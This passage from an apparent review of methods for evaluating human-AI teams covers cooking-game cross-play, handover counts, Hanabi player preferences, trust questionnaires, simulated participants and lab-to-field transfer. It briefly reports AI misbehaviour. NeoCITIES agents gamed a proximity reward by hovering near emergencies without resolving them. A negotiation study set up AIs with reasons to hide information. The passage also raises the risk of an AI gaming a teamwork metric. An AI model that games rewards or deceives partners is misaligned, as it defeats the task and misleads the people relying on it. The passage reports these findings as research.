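Practice from saved states no longer came close to solving the problem in the first two kitchens. AIs trained by self-play had settled on private signals that other AIs didn't understand, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter. The saved states helped much more in Demo Cook, perhaps because an ingredient in the pot is a clue to the recipe no matter who put it there.

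Fictitious co-play, which trains an AI with a varied population of partners, had the smallest gaps in all three kitchens, partly because it scored poorly even with a copy of itself. A small gap is therefore impressive only if the scores are high. Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small population, so the method might do better with a larger one.

A high cross-play score in these kitchens is better evidence of communication than one in the old game, because a team can't reliably cook the right dish unless information passes between the players. But the score still doesn't show how the players shared the work, since one chef could learn the recipe from the other and then do all the cooking.

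### An onion across a counter

*Who is Helping Whom?* measures whether players use each other's work. Suppose a person puts an onion on the counter, and a few seconds later the AI picks it up and adds it to a soup. The person's action made the AI's action possible. To find such pairs of actions in a game's log, the researchers describe each action by what must be true before it and what becomes true after it. Here, "onion on counter" is a result of the person's action and a requirement for the AI's.

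They call this constructive interdependence if it meets two conditions. First, the object has to contribute to the goal, as the onion does when it ends up in a soup. Second, the exchange can't be a loop, where the giver later gets the object back unchanged or the receiver has already held it in the same state. The second condition rules out passing items back and forth without cooking.

Counting constructive handovers can reveal differences in teamwork that don't appear in the score. In Counter Circuit, COLE, which trains with a varied population, and hidden-utility self-play both scored 120 when each AI played with a copy of itself. The COLE pair averaged 10.2 constructive handovers, while the other pair averaged only 1.8.

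The researchers then recruited 36 university students, five for a pilot and 31 for the final study, to play with four AIs in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. The correlation between score and constructive interdependence was 0.81 in Forced Coordination, where neither player can make a soup alone, and 0.19 in Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional. Squaring these correlations shows that score accounts for about 66% of the variation in interdependence in Forced Coordination and 4% in Counter Circuit.

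The researchers conclude that the score is a reliable stand-in for cooperation when the task requires it. But the kitchen's layout makes a strong correlation almost inevitable. In Forced Coordination, one chef can reach the onions and dishes, and the other can reach the pots and the serving area. Every soup therefore needs four handovers, three for onions and one for a dish. At the game's usual 20 points per soup, the students' average scores with the four AIs work out to 11.4, 8.8, 12.1 and 7.1 handovers, and the researchers measured 11.4, 8.7, 12.1 and 7.1. The score and the new measure are nearly equivalent. A high score in this kitchen does mean that the players depended on each other, because they had no alternative, but it is little evidence of how smoothly they worked together.

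In Counter Circuit, students playing with COLE averaged 76 points, or almost four soups, with only 1.9 constructive handovers. The handover count includes only cases in which one player uses what the other has provided. Two chefs who fill separate pots and keep out of each other's way may have divided the work sensibly, so a low count doesn't show that a high-scoring team should have worked differently.

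### Ignored offers and flattering proxies

The researchers also used the log to measure how often an AI failed to use an opportunity its partner had created. They first paired each AI with a simple program that kept putting onions on the counter in Counter Circuit for the AI to use. The AIs ignored between 76% and 100% of these onions. The pair with the AI called MEP averaged only 0.83 constructive handovers, but would have averaged 6.6 if MEP had followed the program's plan. Two other AIs, fictitious co-play and hidden-utility self-play, used none of the onions and scored nothing.

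People did little better in that kitchen. The table shows the share of their offers that each AI ignored, and compares the AIs' team scores with people to their scores with a human proxy.

| AI | Offers ignored, Counter Circuit | Offers ignored, Forced Coordination | Score with proxy and with people, Counter Circuit | Score with proxy and with people, Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 70% | 38% | 100, 76 | 200, 57 |
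| MEP | 82% | 40% | 140, 50 | 180, 44 |
| Hidden-utility self-play | 81% | 41% | 160, 41 | 180, 61 |
| Fictitious co-play | 98% | 37% | 100, 23 | 120, 35 |

The word "offer" overstates the intent behind some of these actions. A person may put an onion on the counter only to free a hand for a dish, and this would still count as an offer if the AI could have used the onion. In a game without speech, researchers can't tell the difference from the log alone. The test with the onion-placing program avoids this problem because the program put the onions there for the AI.

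Scores with the proxy were 1.3 to 4.4 times as high as those with people. Inexperience may explain much of the gap, since 23 of the 36 students had never played Overcooked. But the AIs' ranking also changed. In Counter Circuit, hidden-utility self-play did best with the proxy and COLE tied for last, whereas COLE did best with people. A researcher who had tested only with the proxy would have recommended the wrong partner for these students.

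In a preliminary experiment, the researchers added constructive interdependence to the reward during training. For three of the training methods, handovers increased and the score stayed about the same. They haven't yet shown that people work better with the resulting AIs. An AI could also learn to seek handovers that its partner finds pointless, so the measure may describe teamwork less well once an AI is trained to maximise it.

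### When players prefer a partner that scores no better

Even a detailed log doesn't show what it is like to play with an AI. In the card game Hanabi, two players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player sees the partner's cards but not their own. Players can give a limited number of hints, each pointing out all of the partner's cards of one colour or number. Three mistakes end the game, and a perfect score is 25.

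*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 29 adults played three games with each of two AIs, without being told which was which. One, SmartBot, follows rules written by a programmer. The other, Other-Play, learned by trial and error using a method designed to avoid private conventions, and had the best published cross-play results at the time.

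The scores with the two AIs did not differ significantly, but the players strongly preferred SmartBot. In direct comparisons, they favoured it on seven of eight questions, including which AI they trusted more and which was the better player. The eighth, on mental workload, showed no clear difference.

Three people reached 24 points with Other-Play, just short of a perfect game, but all three still gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. Over three games, each of them scored much more with Other-Play than with SmartBot: 57 points against 28, 68 against 48, and 70 against 35.

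Experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than novices did, but the two groups rated SmartBot similarly. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is hard with an unpredictable partner. One player complained that the AI received information and "just throws it away". Some players reported a low workload with Other-Play because they had given up trying to work with it, so a low workload rating isn't always a good sign.

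The study doesn't prove that the two AIs were equally good. Hanabi scores vary a lot from deal to deal, and a study of 29 people could easily miss a moderate difference. But the three players who scored 24 points show that someone can prefer a partner they scored much lower with.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* reports a later, larger Hanabi experiment in which some learned AIs received the highest ratings, so the dislike of Other-Play doesn't extend to learned partners in general. Score still correlated only weakly with teamwork ratings, at 0.35. Without an AI that played at random, the correlation was only 0.20. The random AI's terrible scores and ratings raised the overall correlation above the level found among partners anyone would consider using.

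Scores and opinions can also agree, as they did for the highest-scoring AI in the cooking study by Zhang and colleagues.

### Questionnaires about cooperation

A player may prefer one partner because it seems more helpful, more predictable or simply more pleasant. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents two questionnaires developed to measure cooperation more precisely.

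The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements, which people rate from 1 to 6. The statements draw on a theory of the qualities that make a good partner in joint work, such as showing its intentions, knowing its limits and responding to direction. One is that the agent "made clear what it wanted to achieve". The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements about the team as a whole, the person's contribution and the partner's.

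Attig and colleagues tested the scales with 409 people in three studies. In one, 94 students played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based AI and a learned AI. On average, they rated the person's cooperativity at 4.1, the rule-based AI's at 3.7 and the learned AI's at 2.4. In another, 182 people checked facts with a chatbot, and in the third, 133 electric-car drivers rated a trip planner. The drivers answered only the cooperativity questions, because the researchers didn't think a planner with so little initiative could make people feel part of a team.

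People answered the cooperativity statements very consistently. They answered the three statements about their own contribution to the team much less consistently in the Hanabi study, so researchers should be wary of using those three alone.

It is harder to show that the scale measures cooperation in particular. The researchers compared it mainly with other questionnaires, and its correlation with perceived competence was 0.74 on average and 0.84 with a human partner. People may largely be rating how capable their partner seems. The Hanabi comparison can't settle this, because the learned AI had trained only with the rule-based one, and AIs trained with a single partner usually play badly with others. A better test would compare two partners that play equally well, only one of which makes its intentions clear.

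After the games, players learned whether their partner had been a person or an AI, and then they answered the questionnaire. Knowing this could explain some of the small difference between the human partner and the rule-based AI, but not the much larger difference between the two AIs, since players knew that both were artificial.

### Stated trust and actual reliance

Researchers often ask people how much they trust an AI because they expect trust to affect how people use it. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested this with 17 US Army aviators in a simulation that is a kind of microworld. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators had to track a target, manage resources, monitor systems and handle communications at once. They could hand any of these tasks to an automated system whenever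 they liked, and the system prompted them to do so when their performance slipped.

Before the trials, the aviators answered questions about how readily they trust automation in general, and after each trial they rated their trust in this system. Those with more general trust tended to report more trust in the system, but neither measure predicted how long they kept the automation on.

Aviators' use of the automation varied more with the task and their workload than with the automation's reliability. They were more likely to switch it on themselves for tracking and resource management, which need continuous attention, and more likely to follow a prompt when they reported a higher workload. They used it about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable.

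The study had only 17 people, so it is weak evidence that trust has no effect on use. A study of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.63 between general trust and reliance, and would usually miss one of 0.3. The system was also conventional automation for separate tasks, not an AI teammate with a shared plan.

Trust and reliance can also differ for good reason. Trust is an attitude, and a person may trust a system but leave it off because the task is easy, or distrust it but use it because there is too much to do. The trust questionnaire may therefore measure trust well and still be a poor substitute for recording what people do. More reliance isn't always better, because someone who never overrides a faulty system relies on it completely.

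### Predicting an AI is different from using it

The task researchers use to collect a measure can also make it misleading. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studied a simulated AI that judged from photographs whether a meal contained more than a certain percentage of fat. The AI was right 75% of the time and explained its answers by either showing four similar meals or listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

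In one experiment, 183 people did a proxy task, a simpler task that stands in for the one researchers care about. They saw a meal, its true fat content and the AI's explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In a second experiment, people judged the fat content themselves with the AI's help. Of its 102 participants, 65 saw explanations of both types.

| Result | Predicting the AI | Judging the meal |
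|---|---|---|
| Preferred explanation | Similar meals (62%) | List of ingredients (63%) |
| More trusted explanation | Similar meals (58%) | List of ingredients (65%) |

People's preferences for explanations reversed when the task changed. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who have to predict an AI's answers must study its explanations, so they favour the kind that takes less effort. People judging meals can skip the explanation and accept the answer, and they may see a list of ingredients as a sign of competence. The landing-prediction study with the lunar lander also used a proxy task, because students forecast an AI's landings but never flew with it.

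The preferred explanation, the list of ingredients, was also worse at helping people notice mistakes. When the AI was wrong, people judged the meal correctly 63% of the time if they were shown similar meals and 48% if they were shown the ingredients. When the AI was right, they did about equally well, at 78% and 81%.

These figures show how much people's reliance depended on whether the AI was right. Each question had two possible answers, so anyone who was wrong when the AI was wrong had agreed with it. With similar meals, people agreed with 78% of its correct answers and 37% of its wrong ones, a difference of 41 percentage points. With the list of ingredients, the difference was 29 points.

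This barely showed in the overall score. Because the AI was right three times out of four, average accuracy comes to about 74% with similar meals and 73% with the list of ingredients. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had responded in the same way, the figures would have been about 71% and 65%. A study with a very accurate AI and a short test can therefore miss a serious weakness in how people supervise it.

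How researchers collect opinions can also affect which option people say they prefer. When 11 people judged meals while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. Talking through each decision may have made them examine the explanations more carefully. Recording players as they think aloud can help researchers explain a game's log, but thinking aloud may also change the behaviour that the log records.

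The experiments by Buçinca and colleagues were short online studies, so even their "actual" task was far from a dietitian's work. But it was closer than the prediction task to how someone would use such an AI, and that difference was enough to reverse the preferences.

### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on what a researcher wants to claim about the AI partner:

| Question | Suitable measure | What to check |
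|---|---|---|
| Does the team produce more with this AI? | Score with people | How well the person and the AI each do alone |
| Can the AI work with unfamiliar partners? | Cross-play, then games with people | Whether a small gap comes from low scores all round |
| Do the players pass on information that only one of them has? | Score in a game with hidden information | Whether the players could guess the information |
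| Do the players use each other's work? | Constructive interdependence | Whether they divided the work in some other way |
| Does the partner seem cooperative? | A questionnaire about specific behaviour | Whether players knew if the partner was a person or an AI |
| Do people use the AI? | Time switched on, or advice followed | Workload and the type of task |
| Do people notice when the AI is wrong? | Their decisions when it is right and when it is wrong | Whether the AI made enough mistakes to tell |

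Using several of these measures gives a fuller picture than using one, but it also makes it easier to find a flattering result by chance. If a researcher compared two equally good AIs on seven unrelated measures, each with the usual 5% chance of showing a false difference, the chance of at least one false difference would be about 30%. Researchers can reduce this risk by deciding before the first game which measure will test their main claim.

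## Do the players, AI partners and working conditions resemble those of real teams?

Even a well-chosen measure describes only the people, AI partners and conditions in the study. The cooking experiment by Zhang and colleagues is typical of current work. Its 73 online volunteers were aged 19 to 72 and received $11 each. They played one short game with each of six AIs, and half finished the whole session within 34 minutes.

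Professionals usually train for their work, get to know their teammates and answer for their mistakes. If they simply scored higher than volunteers with every AI, a study of volunteers would still identify the best AI. The study would be misleading if professionals worked best with a different AI, or if the AI that helps volunteers didn't help professionals.

### Beginners and experts

A player's skill can reverse the effect of an AI's behaviour. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, asked 30 people to build a house of 89 pieces in the video game *Minecraft* with an AI helper that gathered materials and made some of the parts. Each person played three rounds, and the helper followed the same rules in all of them. In one round it explained nothing, in another it displayed a short phrase about what it was doing, and in another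 a diagram of its decision rules.

When building the house alone, 17 players had been fast and 13 slow. The slow players finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation, but the diagram didn't help them. The fast players took longer when the helper explained itself, perhaps because reading the explanation took more time than it saved. Players as a whole still rated the helper with the diagram as more intelligent than the one that explained nothing. Researchers who tested only beginners would have recommended an explanation that may slow experts down.

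These "experts" were 18- to 23-year-olds who built quickly in *Minecraft*. The researchers divided the players only after noticing two clusters in their building times, so a study that plans the comparison in advance needs to confirm the reversal.

Expertise can also shrink an AI's benefit. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), people with little skill at the task improved significantly when an AI recommended answers, though they never became as accurate as the AI. Highly skilled people remained much more accurate than the AI and gained nothing from it. Results for those in between were mixed. A study of beginners can therefore overstate what professionals would gain.

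Experts don't always perform much better than others. Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues gave professional artists and laypeople the same image-generating AI in *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025), and the artists did only slightly better. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024), general experience with video games made no significant difference to performance with an AI teammate. Those players rated their familiarity with games at 73 out of 100 on average, so the study is weak evidence about complete beginners.

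Experts may also use an AI differently from novices. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) followed 20 professionals and found that those with more expertise more often broke the work into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically. Novices more often delegated the work, copied and pasted the output, and checked it only superficially. If players behave the same way, results from beginners will overstate how many AI mistakes a trained team would let through.

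None of these studies compared students with trained pilots or air traffic controllers on the same task with the same AI, which would be the most direct test. Ranes and colleagues studied 17 army aviators but no students.

### Programs that stand in for people

Some researchers replace people with programs. In cooking games, these human proxies imitate people's movements. *Who is Helping Whom?* found that AIs can score far higher with a proxy than with people. Language models can also hold conversations and answer questionnaires, so they could in principle replace every participant in a study.

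Almutairi, Belcher and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents*, compared simulated players with real ones on a rescue mission. In an earlier experiment, teams of three people, a medic, an engineer and a transporter, had searched for 35 victims in *Minecraft*. The researchers gave the same roles to players simulated by the language model GPT-4o mini, with traits based on the real players' averages, and ran the mission 20 times. They then gave the simulated players an adapted version of the real players' questionnaire.

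The simulated players rated their teams lower than real players did on all six dimensions: communication, coordination, trust, leadership, confidence in the team and team processes. The gap was widest for coordination and leadership and narrowest for trust. But the researchers had set trust high in half of the simulated teams and low in the other half, which may partly explain the closer match on trust. The size of the gaps is also uncertain, because the real players had used different scales, which the researchers converted to a common one. Because both groups rated their own teams, the result shows that the model describes teamwork differently from people, but not that its teams worked less well.

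Simulated participants can also mislead researchers about what causes an outcome. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,000 conversations between an AI and a simulated person with conversations between 290 real people and AIs set up in the same way. In some conversations the two sides negotiated over a job, and in others the AI had a reason to hide something. In the simulations, the simulated person's personality strongly influenced the outcome. With real people, the AI's characteristics mattered much more, especially whether it revealed its reasoning.

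Some of this contrast may come from who took part. Half of the simulated people had a disagreeable personality, but only 25 of the 290 real people scored low on agreeableness, which made any effect of that trait harder to detect. This imbalance can't explain the whole contrast, because the real people were much more evenly divided on extraversion.

Language models may also exaggerate effects. Cohen and colleagues cite a replication of 156 psychology experiments in which models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, but the effects were two to three times as large as in people. The number of participants a study needs is roughly proportional to one over the square of the effect size, so a researcher who relied on the simulated effect to plan a study would recruit only about a ninth to a quarter of the people needed.

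Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, also found that GPT-4o did not accurately simulate 30 human participants, though they present this as a case study of the difficulties, not a judgment of the method as a whole. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, calls simulated users unreliable proxies for human ones. Testing an AI with other game-playing AIs is also a poor way to predict people's opinions of it. In the Hanabi experiment reported in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, an AI's score when playing with other AIs (its cross-play score) had no significant correlation with how people rated its teamwork.

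GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini date from 2024, and newer models may imitate people better. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) argues that researchers who use models to make claims about people have to show that the models' answers match people's. A match found with one set-up may not hold with another, because the answers also depend on the wording of the prompt, the order of the options and the personality assigned to the model.

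### A hidden person as the AI

The AI partner may be a stand-in too. In the Wizard of Oz study by Bishop and colleagues, a hidden person played the AI. Schelble, Canonico and colleagues (2020) explain in *Designing Human-Autonomy Teaming Experiments Through Reinforcement Learning* that many teaming researchers used this method because they lacked the computing power and software to build a real AI teammate.

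*Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025) studied reactions to a teammate introduced as an AI. Three players steered one spacecraft through rings in virtual reality, each controlling a different part of its movement. In ten teams, all three were participants. In the other 12, the third pilot was "Alice", an experimenter with expert knowledge of the task whom the researchers introduced as an advanced AI.

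The all-human teams passed through significantly more rings than the teams with Alice. Players with Alice used their controls more often and talked less, and their wider pupils suggested higher arousal. A person controlled Alice, so technical shortcomings of AI can't explain the lower scores, which Qin and colleagues attribute to the presence of an AI teammate.

However, the two kinds of team differed in more than what players believed. The third pilot in an all-human team was another beginner, who could learn with the others, whereas the experimenter had trained to play Alice consistently. The researchers also tested the all-human teams first and then recruited new people to play with Alice, so players were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of team. A cleaner test would put the same expert in every team and tell a random half that this teammate was a person and the rest that it was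 an AI, much as Rosero and colleagues planned to do in a cooking game.

Researchers who use real AI partners can also ask players what they believed their partner was. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), people who recognised that their partner was an AI delegated slightly more than people who didn't, but the difference wasn't significant. Only 56 people failed to recognise the AI, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

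A Wizard of Oz study can show how people respond to a competent partner they believe is artificial, but the hidden expert playing the AI is unlikely to make the mistakes a real AI would. Schelble and colleagues rebuilt NeoCITIES, a simulation in which police, fire and hazardous-material crews respond to emergencies in a fictional college town, so that trained AIs could take any of the three roles. Early versions of these AIs kept vehicles close to an emergency without ever dealing with it, because they were rewarded for getting closer. The researchers fixed this by adding a reward for finishing.

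### Scripted and trained partners

A scripted agent follows rules that a programmer wrote, so researchers know why it acts as it does and can change one rule at a time. Because the *Minecraft* helper was scripted, Paleja and colleagues could show players its actual decision rules. An agent trained by reinforcement learning develops its own habits through trial and error guided by rewards. The private conventions of self-play AIs come from the way they were trained, so not every artificial partner will have them. Similarly, the Hanabi players in the study by Siu and colleagues preferred a rule-based AI to one particular learned AI, and that preference may not extend to other learned AIs.

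The type of AI can affect skill and impressions separately. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), 15 people played against three kinds of AI team:

| AI opponent | Games won by the AI | Share of people who found it most human-like |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.1% | 33.3% |
| Language model for planning, reinforcement learning for movement | 25.6% | 60.0% |

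The purely trained AI hardly ever won, but it seemed human-like to more people than the scripted one did. These AIs were opponents, so the results don't show which would make the best teammate. A researcher studying how people respond to a human-like partner would still get different answers depending on which AI they tested.

### Language models in real-time games

Language models can follow spoken or written requests, which the cooking AIs trained by self-play could not. Their main handicap in fast games has been the time they take to respond. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination*, dealt with this by dividing the work. A larger model interpreted the player's requests, a smaller one chose the next task, and a script moved the chef. Sixty volunteers, 15 in each of four kitchens, played with this AI and with two simpler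 versions that still used the script for movement:

| | Larger model only | Smaller model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to choose a task | 4.16 | 2.30 | 1.07 |
| Score, Ring | 80.9 | 92.5 | 114.4 |
| Score, Bottleneck | 102.4 | 103.8 | 130.3 |
| Score, Partition | 33.0 | 57.7 | 100.3 |
| Score, Quick | 60.8 | 71.2 | 117.2 |

The models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are long out of date, but the pattern is still informative. Players take about three actions per second, so a chef that needs four seconds to choose a task falls some 12 actions behind. The full system scored three times as much as the larger model alone in Partition, where the players need each other to finish a dish, but only about 1.3 times as much in Bottleneck. A slow partner seems to lower the score most when the other player has to wait for it. *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025)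 similarly paired a fast rule-based controller with a slower language model in an AI that also played alongside people in real time.

The versions built by Liu and colleagues differed in more than speed. *ROAR* (2026) isolated the effect of speed by adding artificial delays to AI players in a shooting game, using models that take in both images and text. As the delay grew, the average score fell from 0.33 to 0.12. Some changes that improved the AIs' decisions when they had unlimited time didn't help in real time, because they also slowed the AIs down.

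*DUOCOOK* (Jiao, Regmi and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer vision-language models on full cooking levels, using 20 kitchens based on levels from the commercial *Overcooked* games. Each kitchen had four orders. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 35% of the orders, Muse Spark 1.3 completed 28.8%, and the other three completed between 7.5% and 12.5%. A simple script completed 21.3%, but it received the exact location of every piece of equipment, which the models had to find in a picture.

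These figures don't measure how well the models would cook with a person. A single model controlled both chefs, choosing for each in turn, so it never had to work out what an independent partner wanted. The game also paused while the model chose each action, so delays didn't affect play. In the main test, each model played each kitchen only once, with reasoning effort set low, so the scores may understate what the models can do.

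The low scores don't necessarily reflect poor coordination either. Between 15% and 50% of the models' commands specified an impossible action or the wrong square. In the three kitchens where the chefs had to pass items to each other, GPT-6 Astra completed 58% of orders, well above its overall average, so handing things over was evidently not its main difficulty. A human partner might make up for a model that misreads the picture, or might spend the whole game correcting it.

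### From minutes to weeks

AI agents can now carry out software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Someone working with such an agent has to remember what they agreed hours earlier and may discover its mistakes long after it makes them. A four-minute cooking game is too short to reproduce either problem.

A team's first meeting can give a misleading picture of how the team will develop. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) placed a language-model teammate in 17 student teams for about ten minutes of online discussion a week over five weeks. The AI questioned quick agreement in nine teams and encouraged quieter members to contribute in the other eight. Teams with the encouraging AI rated their own collaboration lower than the other teams did at the start, but higher by the end. Students still rated the encouraging AI as less helpful than the questioning one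 in every session.

A single session would have favoured the questioning AI on both measures. But the researchers changed how both versions worked after the first session, and the change may have improved one more than the other. They also excluded one weekly session because of a technical fault, and the collaboration rating came from only three questions. The crossover is therefore a good reason to run longer studies, but weak evidence that encouraging AIs generally improve with time.

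In the spacecraft experiment, all-human teams outperformed teams with Alice by a statistically significant margin in the second and third sessions, but not in the first. Meanwhile, players came to see Alice as more helpful and trustworthy. A one-session study might have missed the lower performance, and a study that relied on players' opinions would have suggested that things were getting better. The researchers tested each session separately, so it remains uncertain whether the gap grew.

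Studies with workers are beginning to cover longer periods. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time despite recognising its imperfections. In *Missing Pieces* (2024), gig drivers used an AI scheduling aid on seven days within two weeks.

How people are introduced to an AI teammate can also affect how they work with it. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025), 60 people carried out a simulated reconnaissance mission after reading about their AI teammate, practising with it or having no introduction. Those who practised worked out much of what was in the documents and were more willing to take risks and try different ways of controlling the AI, but they reported a weaker understanding of its inner workings. Most game experiments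 offer practice with the controls but little with the particular partner, so their players may experiment less than an established team would.

### Larger teams

Hughes and Habli counted 34 papers on teams of one human and one AI. A pair has one working relationship to manage, but a team of three has three and a team of five has ten.

There is still little evidence that team size changes results. In Sheng and Paleja's study, the new AI had its clear advantage in one kitchen with one human player and in a different kitchen with two, but the study was small enough that this could be due to chance.

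Simulated teams can make adding members look easier than it is. In the simplest map that Almutairi and colleagues used, two simulated rescuers took about 1,903 steps to save all 35 victims, and five took about 731. Multiplying each time by the number of rescuers gives roughly 3,800 and 3,650 steps of combined effort, so the larger team apparently lost nothing to coordination. But all the rescuers had the same role and none of the victims needed treatment, so the rescuers could spread out, which a medic and an engineer who need each other can't do.

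### When talking gets in the way

Most cooking studies forbid conversation, and allowing it doesn't always raise the score. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had 68 people make burgers with an AI based on GPT-4o mini. In different groups, both partners, only one, or neither could send messages. Teams did worst when both could. Most participants felt that messages added to their burden, and they relied more on the AI's actions to understand it.

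In the spacecraft experiment, scores did not differ significantly between silence, a fixed set of command words and free speech. The simulated rescue teams also did as well without messages (about 718 steps to finish) as with them (about 731).

All three tasks let teammates learn a lot without asking. The burger cooks could watch each other, and the rescuers only had to find people and carry them to safety. Conversation should matter more when one person has information the others can't see, or when the team must plan before starting. It is also unclear whether people talk less to an AI. Players talked less with Alice than in all-human teams, but human-AI pairs in *Collaborating with AI Agents* communicated more than human pairs.

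### Unclear goals, high stakes and blame

The team's goal in a cooking game is always clearly to deliver soup, so these experiments come closest to testing unclear goals when they use unclear requests. Liu and colleagues gave their AI 30 difficult commands, including hints such as "Alice Soup is about to timeout!" and requests for "one more" of something the player had mentioned earlier. The full system carried out all ten commands that specified a quantity, nine of the ten hints and seven of the ten ambiguous references, while the smaller model alone carried out six, six and three. Understanding vague language therefore mattered, even though the goal was fixed.

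People at work may also have to decide whether completing a task or understanding it matters more. Ma and colleagues found that ways of working with AI that preserved people's understanding tended to reduce task completion. A game that counts only finished dishes would give the faster way of working a higher score, even if the team would later need that understanding to correct a mistake.

An experiment described as "high stakes" can involve very little real risk. Cohen and colleagues compared high-stakes and low-stakes job negotiations, but no real jobs were at risk, and the only difference was that an early start date was worth up to 2,400 points to the candidate in the first and 800 in the second. With real stakes, people might check an AI more carefully, or they might be too busy to check it at all. The willingness to experiment that Bowers and colleagues saw after practice might also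 disappear if a failed experiment could destroy a real aircraft.

Responsibility is separate from danger, since two people can face the same danger while only one has to explain what went wrong. An operator who expects an inquiry may follow an AI's advice because that is easier to defend, or reject it to avoid being blamed for trusting a machine. None of these experiments made players answer for a failure. Researchers could test the effect of responsibility even in a cooking game by telling a randomly chosen half of the players that they would have to justify each decision afterwards, and having the AI give bad advice at the same moment in every game.

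## Do findings from games and laboratories hold outside them?

The differences between a game and a workplace matter only if they change a study's results. Studying the same question in both settings would test this directly, but researchers have rarely done so with AI teammates. Most comparisons concern general psychology, skill training, older warning systems or AI that reads medical images.

### Comparing hundreds of laboratory and field effects

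In 1999, the psychologists Craig Anderson, James Lindsay and Brad Bushman collected 21 meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Each reported separate average effects for laboratory and field research on the same topic, which gave 38 pairs of effects. Effects that were large in the laboratory tended to be large in the field too, with a correlation of 0.73.

Some laboratory results matched field results well. Giving people difficult goals raised their performance by 0.62 standard deviations in the laboratory and 0.44 in the field. Other results didn't match at all. Ingratiation, such as flattering an evaluator, improved the evaluations people received by 0.38 standard deviations in the laboratory but made them very slightly worse in the field.

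Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, repeated the exercise with 217 pairs from 82 meta-analyses. The overall correlation was almost the same, at 0.71 without one outlier. But 30 of 215 effects, or 14%, changed direction between the laboratory and the field, and some kinds of effect did so much more often than others:

| Laboratory effects | Share that changed direction in the field |
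|---|---|
| Social psychology | 26.3% |
| Work and organisational psychology | 2.8% |
| Small effects, all fields | 22.7% |
| Medium effects, all fields | 6.1% |
| Large effects, all fields | 2.6% |

A high correlation between laboratory and field effects is weaker evidence about any single finding than it may seem. Suppose five laboratory effects are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and each is 0.25 lower in the field. The correlation between the two sets is a perfect 1, even though three effects have shrunk and two have reversed. The correlation would also be 1 if every effect were halved. It measures whether topics keep their relative positions, not whether the effects keep their size or direction.

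Mitchell's figures give a rough idea of how far a single field effect might differ from its laboratory counterpart. He expressed each effect as a correlation between what researchers varied and what they measured. The average effect was 0.17 in both the laboratory and the field, and the differences within pairs had a standard deviation of 0.18. If those differences follow a bell curve, a laboratory effect of 0.17 would usually go with a field effect between about −0.2 and 0.5, which could mean a reversed effect, no effect or one about three times as large.

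The findings of a typical game experiment are less likely to hold elsewhere than the laboratory findings in these pairs. A topic gets a meta-analysis only after many researchers have studied it, usually with some success, and averaging removes the quirks of individual studies. A new result from 25 players and one kitchen has neither advantage.

We can't assume that human-AI teaming shares work psychology's low rate of reversals between laboratory and field. *Reconciling the Two Disciplines of Organisational Science* compared 203 pairs of work-related effects and found an average effect of 0.25 in the laboratory and 0.14 in the field. The correlation between the two sets was 0.61, whereas Mitchell had found 0.89 for work and organisational psychology. The correspondence evidently depends on which topics researchers include. Mitchell concluded that external validity has to be judged "finding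 by finding, setting by setting", as quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*.

### From Space Fortress to the cockpit

One of the best-known cases of transfer from a game to real work is the use of Space Fortress in pilot training. Psychologists developed the video game in the 1980s with money from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. According to *Video games as tools to achieve insight into cognitive processes* (Boot, 2015), they wanted a standard task that many laboratories could use to study how people learn a complex skill.

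The player steers a ship with no brakes or friction while firing missiles at a fortress and dealing with mines. *Parietal plasticity after training with a complex video game* explains that the player must also remember three letters that identify hostile mines and watch a stream of symbols for two dollar signs in a row, which signal a bonus.

Gopher, Weil and Bareket (1994), in *Transfer of skill from a computer game trainer to flight*, gave two groups of Israeli Air Force flight school cadets ten hours of training in the game. One group concentrated on the specific skills the game requires, while the other practised managing attention under heavy demands. In later test flights, both groups performed significantly better than a matched group who had not played. The air force then made the game part of its regular training.

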